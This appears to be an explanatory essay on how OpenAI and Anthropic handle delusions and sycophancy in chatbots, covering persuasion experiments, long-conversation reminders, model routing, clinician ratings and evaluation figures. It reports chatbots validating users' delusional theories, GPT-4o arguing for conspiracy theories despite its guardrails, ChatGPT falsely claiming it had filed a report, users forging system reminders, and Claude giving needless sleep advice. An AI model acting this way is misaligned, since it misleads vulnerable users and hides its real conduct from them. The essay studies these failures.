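If a chatbot can strengthen a false belief by choosing evidence that supports it, it should also be able to weaken one by supplying evidence the believer has missed. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in an experiment published in *Science* in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of conversation. A control group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated.

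Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of 128 sampled claims by the chatbot as true and none as false. The conversations did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened, which suggests that the chatbot wasn't just talking people out of whatever belief they stated. Only about a quarter of the people who had believed a theory moved below the midpoint of the belief scale, so most still leaned towards it afterwards.

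The same three researchers later varied the chatbot's instructions to find out what caused the effect. It largely disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without facts and evidence. In another experiment, with 955 participants, Esther Boissin and her colleagues presented the chatbot as either an AI or a human expert, and it worked about equally well in both cases. These results ease OpenAI's dilemma, because a model that gives a believer good evidence may not need any other technique to change their mind.

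Most of these theories were old enough for detailed rebuttals to exist. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could also reduce belief within days of an event. It reported two experiments with people who held conspiratorial views about the event in question. The first had 472 participants and followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The second had 1,042 and followed the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

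In both experiments, people who talked to a chatbot instructed to reduce their belief ended up believing significantly less than control participants, who either discussed an irrelevant topic with a chatbot or read a fixed fact sheet. Some analyses found reduced belief in other conspiracy theories one to two months later and some didn't, so the evidence for a wider effect is weak.

An ordinary chatbot might do worse with a recent event because its training data may end before the event happened. Under the published Opus 5 prompt, if Claude can't check a claim about events after its training cutoff because web search is off, it should neither confirm nor deny the claim, say that it can't check, and suggest turning search on. This is honest, but a person who already suspects a cover-up may be encouraged when Claude doesn't deny it.

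The same persuasive ability also works in the other direction. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. They then talked to a chatbot with instructions to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false, and rated their belief again. The four studies had 3,996 American participants in total:

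| Study | Participants | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,092 | GPT-4o with its safety guardrails removed |
| 2 | 814 | The standard GPT-4o that OpenAI offered at the time |
| 3 | 818 | Standard GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims |
| 4 | 1,272 | Four newer models from different developers |

In the fourth study, participants also wrote social-media posts about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share them.

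Without its guardrails, GPT-4o was about as good at raising people's belief in conspiracies as at lowering it. The standard version produced very similar results, so OpenAI's guardrails did little to stop it from promoting conspiracy theories when told to. Participants also rated the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy more highly than the one that argued against it, so a developer that trains its model on users' ratings could reward the more harmful conversation. A later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, but people in a real delusional spiral don't automatically get one.

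The instruction to use only accurate claims made GPT-4o much less able to raise belief. Chandra and colleagues found that spirals persist without false claims, but conversation length may explain the difference. The GPT-4o experiment measured one conversation, in which a chatbot that can't invent anything may soon run out of good arguments for a false theory. In a spiral, small effects can build up over hundreds of messages. A rule on accuracy therefore looks well worth having, although it probably also needs a rule on the selection of evidence.

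None of these experiments is direct evidence about delusions. The participants were volunteers from the general public, and many of them changed their minds at least a little after a short conversation. By definition, a delusion doesn't respond to evidence this way. A model that tried the same approach on a deluded user could end up in the long argument that clinicians try to avoid. If the user treats every objection as part of the plot, the model should stop arguing and ask how they are sleeping and who is with them.

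The results also may not carry over to people who think they have made a great discovery. A chatbot can draw on decades of published rebuttals to the claim that the moon landing was faked, but a user's new theory of physics has none, so the model has to find the error itself. The user may also have spent weeks on the theory and told their family about it, which makes the error much more painful to accept than if someone else had invented the theory.

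## From written rule to model behaviour

A published rule has no effect on a chatbot conversation until the developer retrains the model, adds instructions to the text it reads, passes the conversation to a different model, or shows the user a message on the screen. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic do all of these.

### Training on written answers

Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. For sensitive conversations, OpenAI starts from its taxonomies. Clinicians write ideal answers to sample prompts and rate answers from different models. OpenAI doesn't describe the training in detail, but its usual method could use the ideal answers as examples and the ratings as reward signals. The training changes the model itself, so the new behaviour should appear in every product that uses it.

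In 2025, OpenAI trained the improved GPT-5 before it published the rule. Its charts date that model to 3 October, and it added delusions and mania to the Model Spec on 27 October, to make "longstanding goals more explicit".

In a post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic says it rewards Claude for appropriate answers. It decides what is appropriate using people's feedback and data generated from its own ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. Using people's feedback is risky because it can reward sycophancy.

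The tendencies a model learns in post-training may not carry over to situations unlike the training examples. A model that has learned to calm someone who fears aircraft may still praise a theory of mathematics four hundred turns into a conversation. Training for one quality can also weaken another. Anthropic trained its small model Haiku 4.5 to push back, found in testing that users could find this excessive, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5.

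Retraining is also slow, and it doesn't improve older models that remain available. OpenAI's October figures were for GPT-5, while paying customers could still choose GPT-4o.

### Why instructions weaken in long conversations

A developer can change a system prompt in hours, as OpenAI did on the night it noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy. But the system prompt for the Claude apps doesn't apply to Anthropic's API. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm tests without the system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies, so the results reflect how Claude behaves through the API more closely than how it behaves in the apps.

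Even in the app, the clause on psychosis takes up a few sentences of a long prompt. The November 2026 prompt for Opus 5 also covers malware, children's medicine and how to use Claude in a car.

Before each reply, a chat model processes a single text made up of the system prompt, which contains its rules, and the conversation so far. It then continues that text. A 4,000-word system prompt makes up 80% of the text after 1,000 words of conversation and 4% after 96,000 words. Models don't weigh text simply by length, so the instructions don't lose force in proportion, but the reply also depends on much more conversation.

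Mirroring also works against the instructions, since a sudden objection doesn't fit a conversation in which the model has praised a theory in its last 200 replies. When the conversation gets too long for the model to process at once, the app has to drop or shorten part of it. If the app drops the oldest messages, it may remove the one where the user asked whether the theory made sense and keep only later ones that assume it does.

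Anthropic tested how well its newer models could change course by having them continue real conversations from the middle. Users had held these conversations with older Claude models and shared them through the feedback button. The newer model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. In the sycophancy test, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic hadn't selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. Still, it concluded that all three models had significant room for improvement, and it attributed Haiku's better result to the training in pushback.

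Opus 4.5 did far better in a similar test with conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, responding appropriately 91% of the time. A likely reason is that an open statement of despair gives the model a clear signal to change direction, while the latest message in an increasingly grandiose conversation may be another cheerful question about the user's theory.

Nolan reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its safety features can degrade in longer chats. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, but that estimate covered self-harm and suicide, not delusions.

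A new chat starts without the old replies, but memory can carry the belief into it. Suppose ChatGPT has saved the note "The user has developed a new field of mathematics." The next chat then starts with this claim as background, without the discussion that led to it or any doubts the user had. The model may question the claim less than if a stranger had made it in a first message. Users can turn memory off, but someone who believes the note has little reason to.

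### Anthropic's long-conversation reminder

Anthropic's remedy for long conversations is to repeat instructions near the end of the text, in a "long_conversation_reminder" that it can append to the user's latest message. According to the November 2026 prompt, this helps Claude keep its instructions, and Claude should follow the reminder when it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. Because the reminder comes just before the reply, hundreds of earlier messages no longer separate the instructions from the reply.

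Because the reminder appears at the end of the user's message, users can forge one by adding text there and claiming that Anthropic wrote it. Anthropic therefore tells Claude to be cautious about such text, and promises that real reminders will never loosen Claude's restrictions. If Claude follows this instruction, a user can't switch off the rule on delusions with a forged reminder.

Users mainly complain that the reminder made Claude look for illness in ordinary conversations. An article in UX Magazine describes users who saw Claude receive instructions to monitor them for mental health symptoms. It argues that they learned to equate a long conversation with possible mental illness and began to doubt their own thinking, and it predicts that they will leave for competitors.

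Codependent AI, a blog about relationships with AI companions, describes the reminder as invisible to the user. Both accounts could be accurate if Claude sometimes mentions the reminder in its replies. The blog also reports a new wave of reminders in 2026, after many people had moved to Claude because OpenAI removed GPT-4o. These complaints come from committed users and can't show how often Claude misjudged anyone.

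The complaint is plausible, though. Most people with very long conversations are presumably writing novels, fixing software or studying, so a reminder triggered by length alone will mostly reach people who are well. If the reminder also includes an instruction to look for symptoms, the model may mistake an unusual idea for one. And someone who already fears surveillance would have real evidence for that fear if they discovered that a company adds hidden text to their messages.

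Anthropic's current wording partly addresses this. Claude may ignore irrelevant reminders and shouldn't treat reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality. Anthropic's published prompt doesn't include the reminder's text, so outsiders can't check whether it still includes an instruction to watch for symptoms.

### Moving the conversation to another model

OpenAI can also have a different model answer instead of changing the original one. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), the company said it planned to send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which its system detected acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. In OpenAI's tests, such models had applied safety guidelines more consistently.

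By late September, GPT-4o users had noticed the switching and were angry. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. He confirmed that OpenAI had begun testing the system, which he said chooses a model for each message and switches only temporarily. He also said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. But heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* points out that the model can change without the user noticing, and a user who hasn't noticed wouldn't know to ask.

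Turley also described the trigger more broadly than OpenAI had at the start of the month. The September plan gave acute distress as its example, while Turley referred to "sensitive and emotional topics". *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's own unreviewed test, claims that harmless affection is enough to trigger a switch. In one of its examples, the message "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus" caused a switch, Nexus being the user's name for the chatbot. One person's test can't establish how the system works, but Turley's wording makes the claim believable.

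In October, OpenAI (2025) began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning, so that help would arrive sooner. OpenAI had originally routed these messages to slower reasoning models, citing their reliability, so it was now relying more on its training of the faster model.

Routing can fail in several ways. If the detector misses a calm, grandiose message, GPT-4o answers it. If the detector works, the safer model takes over a conversation already full of GPT-4o's praise, much like in Anthropic's test with old conversations, and GPT-4o may then answer the next message. The sudden change to a cooler tone could also feed some delusions. A user with a belief like Alex Taylor's could take it as proof that OpenAI was silencing a conscious being inside ChatGPT.

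The angry users had a fair point about disclosure. OpenAI could have shown a short notice whenever it switched models, which would have kept the protection and told paying customers which model they were using. Asking permission first would have been riskier, because a user in a spiral would probably refuse.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025 but reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice of the model's final retirement. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to other models.

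OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because few people used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That share understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users, so even 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people.

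Retiring GPT-4o protected ChatGPT users from it more completely than routing had, because they could no longer select it. But OpenAI didn't present the retirement as a measure against delusions. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model remained available through the API, so another company's app could still offer it without ChatGPT's routing or break reminders.

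### Break reminders

The break reminders OpenAI introduced on 4 August 2025 don't affect the model. After a long session, a box appears with the message "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" The user can choose "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful".

A reminder triggered by session length requires no judgement about anyone's mental health, so there is no risk of treating a new idea as a symptom. It could help someone who has lost track of time. But it takes one click to dismiss, and a manic person who feels no need for sleep has little reason to heed it. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when the reminders appear, but it didn't say how long a session must be to trigger one or give any evidence that people stop when they see one.

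A more forceful message might not work better. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes research on a different kind of reminder, which tells users that a chatbot isn't human. Linnea Laestadius, the first author, warned that these reminders could make isolated people feel even more alone.

Claude has produced break reminders of its own mid-reply. Noqta (2026), a minor outlet, describes Claude telling users to get some sleep at 8:30 in the morning. It quotes Sam McAllister of Anthropic, who called the habit "a bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models. Noqta blames the wellbeing instructions and the long-conversation reminder, but McAllister's remark doesn't confirm that. Advice to sleep is useful to someone who has been awake for two nights, but that person may mistake it for the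 same glitch if Claude gives it to everyone, whatever the time.

### Safety summaries

Since 2026 OpenAI has also had a way to carry a warning from one conversation to the next. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026), a model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps these "safety summaries" for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health professionals advised on when to create a note and how long to take it into account.

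Suppose a user writes on Monday about wanting to die, then opens a new chat on Wednesday and asks about the effects of a medicine. The question looks harmless on its own, but with the note about Monday's chat, ChatGPT can respond to the danger and leave out details that could help the user die.

Evaluators scored the notes in more than 4,000 tests, giving them an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A factual error in a note can affect several later conversations, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a way for users to read or correct the notes.

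OpenAI limits the summaries to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The summaries might cover a deluded user who threatens a neighbour, because of the threat, but they don't cover one who only believes in a world-saving formula. OpenAI named biology and cyber safety as possible extensions, but not delusions. Ordinary memory can therefore carry the formula into a new chat without any warning about it from the summaries.

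Extending these notes to delusions would help with spirals that continue over many chats, but a mistaken note would do more harm than a mistaken reply. If ChatGPT wrongly recorded a stalking victim's report as a possible delusion, it could respond to her account with doubt in every new chat. A note that she had reported three nights without sleep would be safer than one that interpreted her beliefs.

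In *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026), OpenAI also promised a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support. Someone with bipolar disorder could choose that person while well. OpenAI didn't specify whether signs of mania or delusion would trigger a notification.

### Adler's proposals

After studying Allan Brooks's transcript, Adler published practical proposals on 2 October 2025. The table compares four of them with the closest steps OpenAI has announced. Some of those steps came before his post, and OpenAI hasn't credited him with the later ones.

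| Adler's proposal | Nearest step by OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Make chatbots honest about their own abilities | A Model Spec section on capabilities and limits, August 2026 |
| Run existing classifiers on live conversations and act on the results | Routing on signs of distress, planned in September 2025 |
| Nudge users to end long chats and start new ones | Reminders to take a break, August 2025 |
| Give support teams the staff to handle reports of harm | None in its safety updates of October 2025, February 2026 or May 2026 |

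Adler suggested that developers not only write a principle on honesty but also give the chatbot a current list of its features and regularly test what it claims about itself. Anthropic's prompt contains such a list and tells Claude to admit when it doesn't know something about the product and refer the user to the support site. That answer would have served Brooks better than ChatGPT's false claim that it had sent a report to OpenAI.

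OpenAI adopted the proposal on classifiers only in part. Its router checks for distress in the user, whereas the classifiers Adler ran on Brooks's transcript check for excessive validation by the chatbot. Brooks was excited for much of his spiral, so a distress detector might have found little while the chatbot was agreeing with nearly everything he wrote. Over-validation can also be detected without guessing about the user's health. If the classifiers flagged a series of replies, the company could have a different model review the user's theory.

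OpenAI's alignment research blog describes something closer to this, a model that reads conversations and flags problems. In one example, a user grew frustrated after waiting hours for work the assistant had promised, and the model flagged a breach of the honesty rules. It also flags possible emotional distress. A tool like this could have caught ChatGPT's false promises to Brooks, but the example doesn't show that OpenAI uses it to interrupt live conversations.

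Nudging users to start new chats is probably the easiest to implement of the proposals OpenAI hasn't adopted. When a user returns to the same conversation after a break, the model still has its earlier praise in context and is likely to stay consistent with it. In a new chat, the model would assess the theory without that praise, much as Gemini did for Brooks, provided that memory doesn't carry over the old conclusions. OpenAI could offer a button that opens a chat without memory and asks the model to look for errors in the idea.

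## What the clinicians did

The clinicians who wrote and rated answers for OpenAI's October 2025 model came from the company's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. The network probably grew out of HealthBench, a general medical test that OpenAI released in May 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped build the test.

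HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with a marking scheme written by physicians. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an article in BMJ Mental Health, identified 332 of these conversations as being about mental health. Only three of the 332 (0.9%) concerned psychosis, compared with 89 about postpartum depression. OpenAI therefore needed new test material for delusions, and more psychiatrists and psychologists to write it.

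In early September 2025, *OpenAI's mental health roadmap*, published by Becker's Behavioral Health, reported that more than 90 physicians from 30 countries had helped OpenAI. By late October, OpenAI counted more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) gives a figure of more than 260 mental health experts.

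It is hard to tell from these totals how much work each clinician did. OpenAI counted clinicians among the 170 if they did at least one of four tasks over a few months, so a family doctor who commented once on a draft policy would count the same as a psychiatrist who rated hundreds of replies. The group's work also covered suicide and emotional reliance on the chatbot, and OpenAI didn't specify how many of the 170 worked on psychosis and mania.

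### The four tasks

Some clinicians wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, which may be their most direct influence on the model. Clinicians did not necessarily write the replies OpenAI publishes. OpenAI presents the long reply to the user who feared aircraft as an example of the improved model's behaviour, and doesn't mention whether a clinician approved the wording.

Other clinicians analysed replies that models had already produced. OpenAI calls these analyses "custom" and "clinically-informed" but gives no example. Presumably the clinician explains what is wrong with a reply, for instance that a list of flights helps a sleepless user act on an impulse. Such an explanation is more useful than a low score because OpenAI can turn it into a general instruction.

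Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated the safety of more than 1,800 replies to compare the new GPT-5 with earlier models. Among the 677 replies from mental health conversations, the group that includes psychosis and mania, they found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The other samples were 630 replies from conversations involving self-harm and suicide and 507 from those involving emotional reliance.

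The last task was to give "high-level guidance and feedback" on OpenAI's approach. That phrase could mean anything from a long review of the taxonomy to a single video call.

### What OpenAI decided itself

OpenAI describes its work on these conversations in five steps. It defines the possible harms, begins to measure them, has outside experts review its definitions and policies, changes the model and the product, and then measures again. By this account, the experts come in after OpenAI has written the definitions. For example, the company chose to start with psychosis and mania, and the clinicians it consulted "validated" that choice. Experts can reject a bad list at this stage, but they are less likely to add something the company missed.

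OpenAI also decided what to do with the results. Its clinicians had judged GPT-4o clearly worse than the new GPT-5, yet OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to paying customers for another three and a half months. During that time, it routed some sensitive messages away from GPT-4o. OpenAI has not described giving the clinicians a vote on either decision, or on how many bad replies would rule out a release.

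This is a normal arrangement for advisers, and OpenAI has been open about it. The company wrote when it introduced its expert council that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". But the statement "we worked with more than 170 mental health experts" therefore describes consultation and does not imply that those experts approved the product.

### How often the clinicians agreed

OpenAI reports that experts agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable, so they disagreed on roughly one reply in four.

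Even that overstates how much the experts' judgement had in common, since two people who guess will agree some of the time. Kappa, the measure that Moore's team used for delusional messages, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two clinicians agree on 75% of replies and each judges half of all replies desirable. If they were guessing at those rates, both would say "desirable" 25% of the time and both would say "undesirable" 25% of the time, for 50% agreement by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

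Now suppose each judges 80% of replies desirable. If they guessed at those rates, both would say "desirable" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "undesirable" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. The same 75% agreement now gives (0.75 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22.

| Observed agreement | Kappa if 50% are desirable | Kappa if 70% are desirable | Kappa if 80% are desirable |
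|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the split between desirable and undesirable verdicts, so readers can't calculate kappa from it. OpenAI used challenging conversations, so undesirable replies were probably fairly common, which would favour the higher values. But OpenAI calls the reliability "fair", which could suggest a lower value. On a widely used scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, "fair" means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, and 0.5 would be "moderate". OpenAI may have meant the word in its everyday sense.

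A low kappa wouldn't prove that the clinicians were careless. When nearly all replies are good, a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa sharply, which some statisticians consider a flaw in the measure. Publishing the full table of verdicts would show whether this explained a low kappa.

### Why psychiatrists disagree

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) provide more detailed evidence in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They gave 90 invented prompts to each of four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and collected 360 replies. The prompts varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. They covered the risks of colluding with delusions, reinforcing hallucinations and encouraging mania, as well as suicide, eating disorders and other problems. Three psychiatrists used the same written guide to rate every reply on eight factors.

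The psychiatrists agreed poorly, with intraclass correlations of 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. This measure is near 1 when differences in the scores come from the replies themselves and near 0 when they come mostly from the raters. On one factor, the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm and least about replies on ADHD, so delusions and mania fell somewhere between.

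The raters disagreed systematically, with some consistently stricter than others by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each psychiatrist explained their ratings with a coherent clinical philosophy. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one gave more weight to culture. Hiring more raters wouldn't remove these differences, because they aren't random errors that cancel out.

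With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how typical such divisions are. Its five-point scale also leaves more room for disagreement than OpenAI's choice between desirable and undesirable. But psychiatrists disagree in their ordinary work too. Jafari and colleagues cite DSM-5 field trials in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, even though those clinicians could assess the patient. Someone rating a chatbot reply sees only text and never learns what the user did next.

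Stanford HAI's *Stanford study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* quotes Jafari as saying that the way developers test for safety "poses a danger for users". She is concerned about averaging reviewers' scores. If one psychiatrist wants a deluded user to see a doctor tonight and another wants to keep them talking, a reply that does some of both can score well on average, even though neither psychiatrist might choose it. ChatGPT's long reply about the aircraft reads a little like a mix of what different reviewers might want, but OpenAI hasn't explained how it combines its clinicians' ratings.

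Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that preserve clinicians' disagreement and learn from it. For delusions, a developer could set firm rules where nearly all clinicians agree, such as that the model must never invent hidden microphones to explain a user's fear. Where clinicians disagree, for example on how soon to question the belief, the developer could give the model more freedom to respond to the particular user.

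### The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI announced a smaller advisory group on 14 October 2025. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. The council meets regularly to discuss subjects such as how a model should behave in sensitive situations, but it has no stated power to block a product.

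The council started with eight members, and OpenAI's page later listed six:

- David Bickham, who studies social media and young people's mental health at Boston Children's Hospital
- Mathilde Cerioli, a cognitive neuroscientist at a nonprofit concerned with AI and children
- Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who studies online technology and mental health
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist who also co-founded a company that makes digital games for mental health
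- David Mohr, a psychologist who studies technology for treating depression and anxiety
- Robert Ross, a former paediatrician and head of a health foundation

OpenAI doesn't describe any of the six as a specialist in psychosis or bipolar disorder, although De Choudhury has worked with psychiatrists to detect signs of schizophrenia in social media posts. One of the original members, Sara Johansen, had become OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy by August 2026. She may have more influence on the rules in that job than she did as a council member, but she no longer advises the company from outside.

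The council contributed little to the October improvements, because it first met the week before the announcement, when the improved model already existed. OpenAI had informally consulted many of the members before then, but the consultations it has described were mainly about parental controls. The members helped decide which controls to build first and how to word the messages to parents when a teenager may be in distress. The council and the physician network later worked on the trusted contact feature for adults.

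*OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* objects to the lack of a suicide prevention expert on the council, and adds that OpenAI at first seemed more interested in how ChatGPT could benefit mental health than in new guardrails. OpenAI's announcement partly answers the objection by assigning clinical work on model behaviour to members of the physician network, some of whom work in crisis intervention. The council is better understood as a group on technology and wellbeing, with a strong interest in children, than as the clinical authority behind the rule on delusions.

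### The experts behind MentalHealthBench

OpenAI gave clinicians a more clearly defined job in 2026. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, published on 23 September, presents an open set of test conversations that the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, a Spanish-language report on the accompanying paper, describes the experts as psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries. Some may also be among the 170 from the year before, so adding the two numbers could count some people twice.

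The test has 1,215 synthetic conversations. About 28% are emergencies, 18% are otherwise severe and the rest are not acute. For each conversation, two experts separately wrote criteria for a good reply and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance. The criteria cover qualities such as empathy, clinical accuracy, a sense of urgency and reality testing, which is closest to the rule on delusions.

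In 2025 the clinicians judged finished replies, but now they write criteria and a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks each reply against them. Disagreements between the two experts who write them come up before scoring, when the third expert can deal with them. Outsiders can also read the criteria and object to them.

However, adding up points can rank a harmful reply above a harmless one. Suppose a sleepless user believes that newscasters are sending them messages, and the criteria give 8 points for asking about sleep, 5 for suggesting a doctor, and −10 for agreeing about the newscasters. If OpenAI adds up the points, as it did in HealthBench, a reply that does all three gets 3 out of 13. A brief, harmless reply that meets none of the criteria gets zero, though most clinicians would surely prefer it.

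### Anthropic's outside partners

Anthropic has disclosed much less clinical input on delusions. It names two outside partners in its post on users' wellbeing. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis helplines in more than 170 countries, advised on responding to people in crisis. The International Association for Suicide Prevention is bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts or harmed themselves to advise on how Claude should handle conversations about suicide.

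Both partnerships concern suicide and self-harm. Anthropic names no outside clinician or organisation in the part of the post on delusions and sycophancy. Its in-house experts may include clinicians, but the post doesn't give their professions. To measure whether Claude encourages delusions, Anthropic has one Claude model play the user and another grade the transcript, and people check a sample of the grades. Clinicians may have helped without being mentioned, but Anthropic hasn't published evidence of this comparable to OpenAI's ratings.

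On 31 August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published an evaluation that tested chatbots on simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic contributed anonymised information about how real users talk to their products. More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations including Harvard Medical School and the American Psychological Association, helped define the 14 behaviours that Transluce measured. Half of these have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and half are more exploratory. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic distinguishes established clinical advice from educated guesses in its published rules.

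### Objections to how the companies used experts

OpenAI hasn't published its taxonomies, so clinicians outside the company can't check them. This also matters for the company's statistics, which count a response as "non-compliant" if it falls short of the taxonomy. Few people in a delusional spiral will study a guide to get around it, so the worry that might lead a company to keep one private is less reasonable here than for weapons instructions. MentalHealthBench's open criteria partly address the lack of outside checking, but they don't show where OpenAI's taxonomy draws the line between an isolated delusion and an emergency.

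People who are paid to advise a company may hesitate to criticise it, and those who criticise it may not get more work. In its announcements about the 170 clinicians and the council, OpenAI didn't mention payment or whether members may speak freely about what they saw. Paying them is reasonable, because rating hundreds of distressing conversations is skilled work and a company that relied on volunteers would be criticised for that instead. Disclosing the arrangements would help more than ending payment. Transluce, by comparison, published a template of the legal agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with a statement about its independence.

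The most serious gap may be that people who have had psychosis or mania played only a small part. OpenAI gave all four tasks in its 2025 work to clinicians. For MentalHealthBench, it consulted 44 adults from 16 countries who had used AI for emotional support, but only about conversations that were not acute. According to Diario TI, the paper concludes that users' views complement professional judgement but can't replace clinical and safety guidance. OpenAI has also promised to involve people with "lived experience" in its work with the American Psychological Association on young people.

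Clinicians can judge whether a reply is medically sensible, but they are less able to know how it sounds to someone who has been awake for three nights and trusts the chatbot more than their family. Allan Brooks and Ms. A have been in roughly that position and could describe which replies drew them further in and which made them doubt. Consulting people who have recovered from delusions does call for caution, because reading conversations about delusions could distress them and their memory of an episode may be incomplete. But the suicide-prevention association that advises Anthropic includes people with personal experience of suicidal thoughts, a subject at least as painful.

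## The improvements the developers measured

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its clinicians' ratings and two other measurements of the version of GPT-5 that it deployed in ChatGPT on 3 October. All three show improvements, ranging from 39% to almost 90%.

### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

The table covers only OpenAI's "mental health" category, which includes isolated delusions, psychosis and mania.

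| Measure | Result for the October GPT-5 | Baseline | Sample | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant responses in production traffic | 65% fewer | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | Challenging live conversations, number not given | OpenAI's own estimate |
| Undesired responses on challenging conversations | 39% fewer | GPT-4o | 677 responses | Psychiatrists and psychologists |
| Compliance on a deliberately hard test | 92%, up from 27% | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | More than 1,000 conversations | Language models |

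When OpenAI announced the update, it claimed to have reduced responses that fall short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%. The estimated reduction was 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

The exact scores on the hard test, 0.273 and 0.926, are in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. OpenAI's announcement described the scores as compliance with its desired behaviours, but the addendum calls the metric "not_unsafe", the share of replies without content that OpenAI's policies disallow, which is a lower standard. Under the Model Spec, a reply that gently questions a stressed user's belief but ignores the stress has only "minor issues", so it would probably pass. By the same standard, the August GPT-5 produced disallowed content in nearly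 three quarters of the test conversations.

### Why the results differ

On the hard test, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 65 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 89%. The 65% production figure is a relative reduction, so its match with the 65-point drop is a coincidence.

OpenAI published neither the failure rate before the update nor the rate after it, so readers can't tell from the October figures how often ChatGPT still affirmed a delusion in real use. If the August GPT-5 got 40% of these live conversations wrong, a 65% relative reduction would leave 14%, but if it got 4% wrong, 1.4% would remain.

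OpenAI's choice of test conversations probably explains much of the larger drop. It built the hard test around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and selected examples likely to produce bad responses. This was meant to leave room for improvement, but it also favours any new model over the old ones. OpenAI warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

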